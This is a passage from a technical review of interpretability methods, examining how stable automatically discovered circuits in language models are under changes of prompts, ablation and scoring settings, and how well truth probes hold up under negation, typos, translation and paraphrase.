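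A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave results similar to those from the copying task. It used phrases like "The curtains near the scaffold", with nouns from three frequency bands. Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. The own-band advantage was 0.2 to 1.9 points, and only Pythia-410M's remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

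Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This supports the view that the asymmetry in copying came from circuit size. Makou and colleagues did not repeat the swap test for agreement.

### Source-level and edge-level evaluation

Whether a circuit appears to transfer also depends on how strictly researchers evaluate it. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected and corrupts all the others. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes any of them. Makou and colleagues say most circuit studies work at the level of components or sources.

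Suppose component P passes a signal to components Q and R. Each of those two adds 2 to the logit of the right answer if it receives the signal, and the model chooses that answer only if the total is above 3. A search finds every edge except the one from P to R.

| Edge | In the circuit? | Edge-level | Source-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| P to R | No | Corrupted | Kept |
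| Q to output | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| R to output | Yes | Kept, but R has no signal to pass on | Kept |
| Total added to the right answer | | 2 (model is wrong) | 4 (model is right) |

Source-level evaluation restores the missing edge because P is also the source of an edge that the circuit includes, so the circuit appears complete.

Makou and colleagues measured this effect on the core of edges shared by all five sets' circuits. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, an inflation of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the inflation was 22 points. Source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points to the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's full circuits, because they already scored 88% at edge level. But a researcher who tested the core only at source level would conclude that it explains nearly all of the behaviour, even though most of the necessary edges are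 missing.

Transfer tests are too easy to pass at source level, because two circuits with different edges count as the same circuit if they have the same source components.

### Why several circuits can explain one behaviour

Redundancy in the model is one reason ACDC can find different circuits on different samples. Suppose two edges carry the same signal and either is enough. When ACDC tests the first edge on one sample, corrupting it changes the output by slightly less than the threshold, so ACDC drops it and must then keep the second. On another sample, the change is slightly above the threshold, so ACDC keeps the first edge and can drop the second. The two circuits then share neither edge, although the model hasn't changed.

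The unstable edges in the copying task seem to be borderline cases. Makou and colleagues ranked all edges by a separate measure, their EAP-IG scores, and checked whether each edge ranked high enough to be included in a circuit of the same size. Between 59% and 84% of the edges unique to one set would have been excluded, compared with 20% to 32% of the edges common to all five.

When the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small are disabled, backup heads take over their role. Because of such backups, an experiment that disables one component at a time can miss a component that the model normally uses.

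A behaviour can have several valid explanations even without sampling noise. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list and test every possible circuit. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

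The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The search found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Méloux and colleagues then found, for each circuit, an average of 536 ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that matched their activations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places where the network might implement them. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so passing this causal test was not enough to identify which algorithm the network used.

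The search didn't require the 85 circuits to be minimal, so some may be copies of others with extra parts added. The competing algorithms are a more serious problem because they describe different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody can count every circuit in a language model, but these results give little reason to expect a single explanation there.

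Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is good enough for predicting or controlling the model. That is easier to accept for XOR, which has only four basic inputs to check, than for a language task, where two circuits could agree on every tested prompt and still differ on untested ones.

### Telling the causes apart

More data and transfer tests help to distinguish the three explanations for a changed circuit.

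| Cause | Effect of using more prompts in each search | Running each circuit on the other's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Circuits become more alike | Both usually work |
| Several valid circuits | Differences can remain | Both work |
| Change of mechanism | Differences remain | At least one fails |

Noise and non-uniqueness often act together, because noise can determine which of several valid circuits the search returns. Makou and colleagues didn't vary the number of prompts per search, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributes.

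A circuit can fail to transfer because the search removed too many edges, even if the mechanism is the same. To test directly whether the mechanism differs, researchers can disable parts of the intact model, as Makou and colleagues did in the task with two rules. If disabling one group of components damages only the first behaviour and disabling another group damages only the second, the model uses different mechanisms for the two.

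A successful transfer is not conclusive either. The model might use two complete routes on every prompt, so a circuit containing either one would work everywhere. Detecting this would require disabling several circuits separately and together, which Makou and colleagues didn't do.

Their circuits could also fail to show differences within a component. An attention head can carry different signals on different prompts, as one does in IOI when the order of the names changes. The edges would stay the same, so comparing them would not reveal the change.

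### Edges that act at different positions

Most automated searches, including those of Makou and colleagues, also ignore token positions. They give each edge one score for the whole prompt, usually by summing its scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can distort the ranking of edges in two ways.

When an edge's scores are summed across positions, positive and negative scores can cancel. An edge that scores +10 at one position and −9 at another has a total of 1, so it ranks below an edge that scores 2 at a single position. Small scores can also add up. An edge that scores 1 at each of 15 positions has a total of 15, so it ranks above an edge that scores 10 at the one position that matters.

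Haklay and colleagues measured both effects for IOI in GPT-2 small. When they ranked the edges with and without cancellation, 17.1% of the top 1% of edges differed, while different samples of prompts changed only 3.9% of them. For the other effect, in which small scores add up, the corresponding figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

Ignoring positions can make circuits look more or less stable than they are. If a new template makes an edge act at a different position, the edge's total effect across positions may stay the same, which hides the change. If the template adds a position where the edge has the opposite effect, the two effects may cancel in the total, and the edge may drop out of the circuit even though it still has its original effect.

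Their method, PEAP, scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the links through which an attention head reads from other positions. For each link, it recomputes the head's output with one input taken from the corrupted prompt, then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient, as attribution patching does.

Averaging these scores over prompts is difficult when the prompts have different lengths. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the subject "war" is one word, but "Black Plague" would be two. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans, such as "subject" and "start year", and add up the scores within each span. A language model can choose the spans, and it does better when given information about which tokens most affect the output.

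Haklay and colleagues tested the method on IOI, Greater-Than and a set of sentences that reveal gender bias, using GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. Circuits with positions were much smaller than ordinary circuits that matched the full model's answers equally often, with orders of magnitude fewer edges on Greater-Than. The researchers didn't test whether circuits with positions are also more stable when the prompts change.

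The choice of spans can also affect the result. On Greater-Than, small circuits did worse when one span covered all four digits of the start year than when the first two and last two digits had separate spans. The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt, so a scheme that labels names by their role can't cover both name orders in IOI.

Makou and colleagues checked whether positions could have hidden a difference between their frequency bands. They rescored the edges separately at each position and compared the distributions of the shared edges' scores across bands. These were nearly the same, though the small differences were statistically reliable. They didn't search for position-specific circuits or test whether such circuits transfer.

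They also changed positions directly by removing the ten distractor words. In Pythia-160M, the circuit found on the longer prompts, which included the distractors, scored 88.9% on the shorter prompts, while the circuit found on the shorter prompts scored 82.7%. On the longer prompts, the short-prompt circuit scored 80.4% and the long-prompt circuit scored 92.4%. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.539. A shift in position did not by itself require a new mechanism, as with the agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, which mostly kept working when the phrase became longer.

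### One word that changes the result

Changing a single word can affect whether the model succeeds. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* tested GPT-2 small on 300 IOI prompts with varying names, objects, places and templates. The largest effect came from an object, not a name. The model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts about "the keys" (93.3%), but on only 19 of the other 255 (7.5%). In five runs with different random prompts, the failure rate for keys ranged from 75% to 93.3%.

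The study then searched 24,576 sparse features of the model's activations at layer 8 for a cause of the failures. One feature was about 56 times as active on failed prompts as on successful ones, and its automatically generated label was about cryptographic keys. One possible explanation is that the model confuses ordinary keys with encryption keys and that this disrupts its choice of name.

Further tests did not support that explanation. If the feature caused the failures, removing it should have raised accuracy on the keys prompts, but accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. The feature was also the strongest correlate of failure in only one of the five runs, even though the effect of the word was stable across samples. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations predicted failure with an AUC of 0.929, about the same as one trained on the top 100 features (0.927). The cause could still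 be a combination of features or something in an earlier layer.

The scoring may also explain some of the failures. The study counted an answer as correct only if the model's first word was the right name. "John gave the keys to" could easily continue with "the", which would count as a failure even if the model ranked "Mary" above "John". Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, and by that measure GPT-2 small rarely failed. The same comparison on the keys prompts would show whether the model ranked the wrong name higher or only ranked another word above both names.

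## How far does a circuit depend on the comparison prompt and the scoring method?

A patching score is always relative to a comparison, usually the corrupted prompt. That prompt is part of the dataset, and it determines what the experiment tests.

The comparison prompt affects which components activation patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that process the landmark. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds those that store the prompt's language, and may miss those that recall the fact.

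### Two corruptions of one prompt

The same thing happens in IOI. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt the clean prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to".

| Prompt | Names in order | Right answer | Place of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John, Mary, John | Mary | Second |
| Names swap roles | John, Mary, Mary | John | First |
| Names swap roles and places | Mary, John, Mary | John | Second |

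Both corruptions change the right answer to "John". Suppose that one head signals only that the answer is the second name. The first corruption changes the head's activation, so patching gives it a high score, but the second leaves its activation the same, so its score is zero. A researcher who used only the second corruption would leave this head out of the circuit, even though the model uses it on the clean prompt.

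*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that, on a task about computer code, patching missed the part of the circuit that copies the variable name because both prompts in each pair used the same name. Mean ablation gave more complete circuits. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) addresses this problem on multiple-choice questions by using two corruptions, one that changes the symbol of the correct option and one that changes its content.

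The circuit found also depends on the direction of patching. Suppose component C works only if both A and B do. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so corrupting components one at a time finds all three. Restoring only A in a corrupted run doesn't bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, so restoring components one at a time finds only C. If C needs just one of A and B, the results reverse, because corrupting one has no effect while the other still works.

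### Scores that depend on the ablation

To test a circuit on its own, a researcher has to overwrite, or ablate, the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices in how to do this, including what to ablate, at which token positions and with what values. The seven earlier studies they reviewed used seven different combinations.

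Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit recovers 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They ablated whole attention heads by replacing their activations with averages at the token positions the circuit specifies. Miller and colleagues changed one part of this method at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use activations from individual prompts instead of an average | Falls |
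| Ablate at every token position | Falls |
| Average the replacement activations over more prompts | Rises |
| Use prompts in which the right name comes second, not first | Rises |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Rises |

The drop in the second row was statistically significant for heads but not for edges. The 150% figure comes from the researchers' online summary, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, which also reports that averaging over only about four prompts reproduces the original 87%. They suspect that such a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a better average only removes information.

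The choice of replacement can decide whether a circuit appears to work. One circuit in Pythia-2.8B names the sport that an athlete plays, out of three possible sports. Its accuracy fell to zero when Miller and colleagues used activations from a prompt about another athlete instead of averages. That athlete always played a different sport, so the replacement favoured a wrong answer. Averages don't do this, and ablating the whole model with them gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. The original researchers wanted to find where the model recalls the sport, not a complete circuit, so this result doesn't refute their finding.

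Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing that edge's activation with its value on another input therefore changes nothing, and the edge is left out of the circuit, whereas replacing it with zeros destroys information the model uses, so the edge is included. Both circuits are correct for the same model and inputs, and they differ only because the activation was replaced in different ways.

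An earlier benchmark defined the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, but tested search methods that replaced them with activations from other inputs. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit using the same replacement as the methods, and made every method work with edges, all three found that circuit perfectly.

They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that detect that a name comes next should replace activations outside the circuit with zeros. Replacing them with their average over IOI prompts preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Two researchers who use different ablations can therefore report different IOI circuits and both be right.

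### Does later work still find this?

A circuit's score can depend heavily on the ablation method, although the effect varies with how much of the model the researcher ablates. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used ablation with corrupted prompts to find circuits that complete the documentation of a Python function. When tested with mean ablation instead, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. Among comparison circuits from the unmodified models, those that still worked under a different ablation method generally kept most of the model's edges.

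This could explain why Li and Subramani found much less sensitivity. They removed only each task's circuit, which is a small part of the model. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount whether they used zeros or averages, with a correlation of 0.97.

The scoring method made a much larger difference. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching (RelP), which also multiplies an activation difference by a gradient but calculates the gradient by different rules. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.23. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

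The circuits also differed in how much the model's accuracy depended on them. With accuracy measured as a share of the model's original accuracy, removing an EAP-IG circuit lowered it by 56 percentage points more than removing random components of the same kinds. For RelP circuits the difference was only 11 points, so the two methods were not finding equally good versions of the same circuit.

Some methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement for an ablated head's output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for GPT-2 small's backup heads on IOI. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on the replacement. The paper's conditional ranking gave an AUC between 0.941 and 0.974 across all four replacements. A backup head does little until the main head stops working, so ablating it alone is a poor test with any replacement.

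*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) presumes that a circuit depends on how it is tested. It measures the effect of removing a fixed set of heads and of patching them in each direction, without assuming that one circuit must fit all three tests.

### Changing the settings on the same data

Méloux and colleagues tested seven combinations of settings on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while keeping the prompts fixed. They varied the scoring method, the way of combining scores across prompts, and the replacement activations. They compared each circuit with a median circuit. On each task, the median circuit is identical to at least one of the seven circuits. The error columns again show circuit error.

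| Scoring method, combination, replacement | Greater-Than: edges | Overlap with median | Error | IOI: edges | Overlap with median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.417 | 20% | 3 | 0.286 | 69% |
| EAP-IG on activations, sum, corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.098 | 20% | 12 | 0.125 | 69% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, median, corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.086 | 20% | 6 | 1.000 | 69% |
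| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, average | 28 | 1.000 | 19% | 7 | 0.182 | 72% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, average by position | 33 | 0.298 | 41% | 6 | 1.000 | 82% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.571 | 20% | 7 | 0.182 | 69% |
| Gradient at two endpoints, sum, corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.419 | 20% | 9 | 0.071 | 69% |

The overlap falls to 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI, while the error mostly stays the same. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the variants of EAP do not converge on one circuit.

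The index exaggerates some of these differences because the circuits are so small. On IOI, all but one have fewer than ten edges. The value of 0.071 comes from circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge, and sharing a second would have raised it to 0.15. On Greater-Than, the value of 0.086 comes from a 10-edge circuit that shares three edges with the 28-edge median circuit. Even if all ten had matched, the index would have been only 0.36.

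The index can also be low when one circuit contains the other. The 16-edge circuit that scores 0.571 on Greater-Than lies entirely inside the median circuit. In the version of Llama-3.2-1B without instruction tuning, the lowest index on IOI was 0.016, because one setting returned 448 edges and the median circuit had only seven, all of which were among the 448.

Some of the disagreement is real. When EAP-IG interpolated between activations instead of inputs, only four of the 17 edges it found for Greater-Than were in the median circuit. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this variant found five edges, and only one was among the 20 in the median circuit. Most other settings agreed well with the median circuit in that case.

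Two of the IOI rows confirm Miller and colleagues' point about ablation. Both settings with an overlap of 1.000 returned the same six edges, but the error was 69% in one and 82% in the other. The difference must therefore come from how each setting runs the circuit.

The error is steady, and in the five settings that use corrupted prompts, the KL divergence from the full model is also the same to two significant figures on both tasks. Such a close match is surprising for circuits with so few edges in common. Many different circuits might explain the behaviour equally well, but perhaps circuits this small barely affect the output, and the corrupted activations around them determine the answer. Scoring an empty circuit in the same way would test the second explanation.

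### Changing the strength of the corruption

A researcher can also corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the encodings of its tokens. Méloux and colleagues did this in GPT-2 small at nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed as the noise grew, and their overlap varied most near an amplitude of 0.2.

Weak noise shows which components respond to a slight disturbance, while strong noise can erase information the model needs. The peak near 0.2 may mark the transition between the two, where the model still recovers the answer under some random draws of noise but not others. Zhang and Nanda found a similar sensitivity in earlier experiments on factual recall, where slightly weaker noise let the model recover the right completion. They recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise, partly because noise may create activations unlike any that real text produces. The 0.2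 value is specific to this model and these tasks, so it is not a general threshold.

### Why faithfulness varies between prompts

Even with all settings fixed, a circuit's score can vary widely from prompt to prompt. Miller and colleagues found IOI prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference. They argue that a good circuit should have low variance, since otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average.

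Wu and colleagues argue that this variance is largely harmless, because unfaithfulness is the gap between the circuit's effect and the model's, divided by the model's effect. A gap of 0.2 gives an unfaithfulness of 0.05 if the model's effect is 4, but 20 if it is 0.01.

To test whether the variation came from averaging edge scores, which could produce a circuit that suits some prompts better than others, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt. Scores still varied greatly. On one agreement template in GPT-2 small, most prompts had low unfaithfulness, but one reached 20.

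The worst scores usually came from prompts on which the model's effect was close to zero. When Wu and colleagues measured the gap without dividing by the effect, the gap instead tended to be larger on prompts with large effects. Both patterns generally held across templates in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. Greater-Than was a partial exception because the gap rose and then fell as the effect grew, so they excluded the top 30% of each template's range of effects from that check.

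Division alone doesn't explain why the gap fails to shrink in proportion to the effect. Wu and colleagues attribute this to "selective contribution scaling", meaning that when the model responds more strongly to a prompt, its most important edges contribute much more while the many minor edges contribute about the same. The invented figures below show how this affects a circuit that contains only the important edges.

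| | Strong effect | Weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of edges in the circuit | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Contribution of edges left out | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model's effect | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The circuit leaves out the same amount in both cases, but that amount is 5% of the strong effect and two thirds of the weak one.

A single prompt is also a poor test because a bad circuit can match the model on it by chance. Adding edges may then worsen the score even as the circuit becomes a better description of the model overall. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a pessimistic score, which is the worst unfaithfulness they measured at a given circuit size or any larger size.

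Their argument explains the most extreme scores well, but not every kind of variation. On IOI, Miller and colleagues found that scores for even the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. For a prompt with GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, that is a range of about 1.8 logits. A few prompts with tiny effects can't produce a spread that wide in the middle of the distribution.

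A small gap can matter, too. If the model scores "Mary" only 0.01 above "John", a circuit whose gap is off by 0.2 can favor the wrong name. Dividing that error by 0.01 exaggerates its size, but anyone who wants to predict the model's output in close cases needs to count such errors.

Nor does division explain failures on measures that don't use it, such as the IOI circuit's high KL divergence on its worst prompts.

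Scores can also be far from 1 for a whole dataset. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness score of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M on a type of ambiguous sentence. The score moved unevenly towards 1 as the researchers included more of the model's features, so the original circuit was missing important parts.

The borrowed circuit that seemed to push GPT-2 small towards the wrong verb form is a more serious failure. The full model gave the right form a probability 0.120 higher than the wrong form. The prompt's own circuit favoured the right form by 0.072, but the borrowed circuit favoured the wrong form by 0.224. Wu and colleagues don't give the score on the corrupted prompt, which is the baseline for measuring the circuit's effect, so the borrowed circuit may have had little effect. Either way, its score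 was 0.344 below the full model's, a gap nearly three times the model's preference for the right form.

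## Do probes for truth survive a change of wording?

A probe needs labelled examples rather than a comparison prompt, and the wording of those examples can be a confounder. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that a linear direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones, and that such directions carry over to new topics and sentence structures. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested truth probes from two other studies and found that the probes failed on negated statements. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, note that these probes failed even when their training data included negated statements.

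Wording may account for some of what these probes learn. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the words alone, with no access to a model, using pairs of datasets from Marks and Tegmark. In one pair, the training statements said that one number is larger than another, and the test statements said that one number is smaller than another. The classifier scored 0% on the test, presumably because the same numbers now required the opposite label. The published probe for Llama-2-13B scored 7%, almost the same as the classifier that saw only words. The probe for Llama-2-70B scored 55%, close to guessing.

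### Frozen and retrained probes

Researchers often treat two tests as one. A transfer test checks whether the original probe, without retraining, works on a new wording. The other test trains a new probe on the new wording and evaluates it on held-out examples with that wording. This checks whether the model still separates true from false under the new wording, though the new probe may pick up a new confounder.

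Negation shows how the results can differ. Bürger and colleagues explained the failures on negated statements in 2024 with two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false in every sentence. The other also separates them, but the opposite way round when the sentence contains "not". Let g and p be the sizes of these two signals. The activations then have these coordinates:

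- True affirmative statement: (g, p)
- False affirmative statement: (−g, −p)
- True negated statement: (g, −p)
- False negated statement: (−g, p)

A simple probe trained on the affirmative statements points along (g, p). It scores true affirmative statements at g² + p² and true negated statements at g² − p². False statements get the same scores with the sign reversed.

| g and p | Score, true affirmative | Score, true negated | Frozen probe on negated statements |
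|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | −3 | Always wrong |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 | Guesses |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 3 | Always right |

A retrained probe would be right in all three cases, because the true and false negated statements are always on opposite sides of zero.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found much the same sequence across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From layer 4 to layer 10, the AUC on negated sentences was about 0, so the probes ranked nearly every false sentence above every true one. At layer 7, the signal that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and the general signal only about 10%. The two were equal at layer 12. In the middle layers, the general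 signal became the larger of the two, and the probes worked on negated sentences without retraining. A study of a single layer could therefore have reported reversed rankings, chance performance or success, depending on the layer.

A frozen probe can also fail on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested probes on sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, but one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore carried information about whether the statements with longer lists were true, but the frozen probe detected little of it.

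### Retraining on unfamiliar text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ran the retrained test on ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets. True-False contains simple statements about things like cities and animals, and the other three (TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA and MMLU) pair questions with right or wrong answers. They changed the text in five ways:

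- between one and five random typos
- stray punctuation marks, as often as every five characters
- unusual word order, as in "Much to learn, you still have"
- negation, with the labels reversed to match
- machine translation into French and Spanish

After each change, they trained new linear probes and small neural network probes. They also asked the model whether each statement was correct and measured the probability of each answer, a method called P(True).

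To measure how unfamiliar the text had become, they used perplexity, which is high when a model finds text surprising. For N tokens, where P(uᵢ) is the probability that the model gave token i after reading the tokens before it,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(uᵢ))

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. If a typo lowers the last probability to 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16. For OLMo, a model with public training data, Haller and colleagues confirmed that text with higher perplexity tends to contain phrases that are rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

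In Llama-3.1-8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements, but their AUCs fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of AUC against perplexity for this model. A more negative slope means a faster decline.

| Method | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Neural network probe | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
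| P(True) | −0.64 | −1.25 | −0.78 | −1.95 |

The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation and can't be below −1. The slopes must be in some other units, so we can't use them to work out how much a given change lowers AUC.

The slopes are also hard to compare between models. Llama-3.1-70B had the steepest slope on True-False, at −1.53 for the neural network probe, and Haller and colleagues suggest that scale may make the representations less robust. But larger models usually have lower perplexity on text. If the same typos raise their perplexity by fewer points, the slope will be steeper even when the AUC falls by the same amount.

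At the other extreme, Gemma-3-4B had a slope of only −0.07. Its linear probes had slopes and standard errors of 0.00 on all four datasets, which suggests that they never rose above chance rather than that they were robust. Haller and colleagues similarly left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes because its AUC started at only 0.59.

### Does the changed text still mean the same thing?

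One objection is that some of these changes destroy information. Five random typos in a short sentence can make a city's name unrecognisable, and a machine translation can be wrong. If the model can no longer identify the city, its activations shouldn't separate true statements from false ones.

The P(True) results support this objection. Llama-3.1-8B's own true-or-false judgments got worse about as fast as the probes did, or faster. The probes may therefore be correctly detecting that the model has trouble processing the text. Even on the MMLU questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, the neural network probe declined, and slightly faster (−0.67) than on all the questions (−0.53).

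Negation and translation show that unfamiliarity is only part of the explanation. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the AUC of the retrained probes, as the two-direction account predicts. Translation also left perplexity about the same but lowered the AUC considerably.

Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer for each probe using the original text and kept that layer for every changed version. If the model needs more layers to process a misspelt or translated sentence, information about its truth might appear in a later layer than the one probed. Repeating the layer search for each changed version would test this.

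They didn't test ordinary paraphrases, because these are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning. Their results are good evidence that damaged or unusual text weakens the separation between true and false statements, but they are less informative about the rewording users do every day.

### A frozen probe on paraphrased questions

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested probes on paraphrased questions, and they failed almost completely. Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers, then trained a linear probe to tell the two versions' activations apart. The paraphrase test used 106 held-out questions, reworded with synonyms, with a new sentence structure, or by translating them into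 another language and back.

| Model | AUC, original questions | AUC, unrelated exam questions | AUC, paraphrased questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma-2-2B (three runs) | 1.000 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 |

The middle column shows that the probe was nearly perfect on school biology and college physics questions in four of the five models. This is hard to reconcile with Zolfaghari's conclusion that the direction depends on the surface phrasing of the questions, because a probe tied to the phrasing of TruthfulQA should fail on those subjects. It is also strange that swapping in synonyms reduced performance as much as translating the whole question twice. Something common to all three paraphrase conditions may have caused the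 drop.

The probe may be detecting the fine-tuning itself. An ordinary truth probe compares true and false statements inside one model, but this probe compares two models with different weights, so it can succeed by detecting which model produced the activations. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two versions of the model on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe could still tell them apart with an AUC of 0.99 or more. The direction that separated them had little in common with the honesty direction. But each pair of fine-tuned models may differ in its own way, so the probe in the main experiment could still be detecting a difference unrelated to honesty.

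The models in the paraphrase test may also have been fine-tuned with different settings from the original pair, because Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment. If the probe had learned to recognise the original pair, it could fail on a new pair regardless of the wording. The test lacks a control for this, namely the AUC on the same 106 questions before paraphrasing. The result is therefore weak evidence about paraphrases, and even weaker evidence about truth probes in ordinary models.

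### Training on more varied data

There is better evidence that a probe trained on one dataset does poorly on others, and that more varied training helps. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% across eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. When they trained on 41 datasets, accuracy on those eight rose to about 70%, although none of the 41 came from the same kinds of task as the eight.

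The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples, since ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800. But the probes had only a modest advantage over asking the model directly. Llama-2-7B was 65% accurate when Liu and colleagues asked it whether each answer was correct, and in Llama-2-13B the best probe beat direct questioning by only 1.2 percentage points. GPT-4 wrote the false answers for several of the datasets, so a probe could have learned to recognise its style, and that shortcut would carry over between those datasets.

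More recent work also supports training probes on varied data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes in Llama-3.3-70B transferred well between five types of truth, including empirical, logical and fictional truth, but failed on some kinds of lying. A probe trained on all the domains together worked on all of them, so one direction can work for every domain in the study. This test was easier than Liu and colleagues' because the probe had training data from each domain.

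Another approach is to remove the shortcuts from a single dataset. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on a model's own answers to trivia questions. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer, and the probe had to predict whether that word described the answer accurately. The training data contained equal numbers of correct answers marked "True", correct answers marked "False", wrong answers marked "True" and wrong answers marked "False", so neither the answer's length nor the added word predicts the label by itself.

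They compared these probes with ordinary ones, which predict directly whether the answer is correct. The table shows the AUC on two datasets that neither kind of probe was trained on.

| Model | HaluEval, balanced | HaluEval, ordinary | PopQA, balanced | PopQA, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

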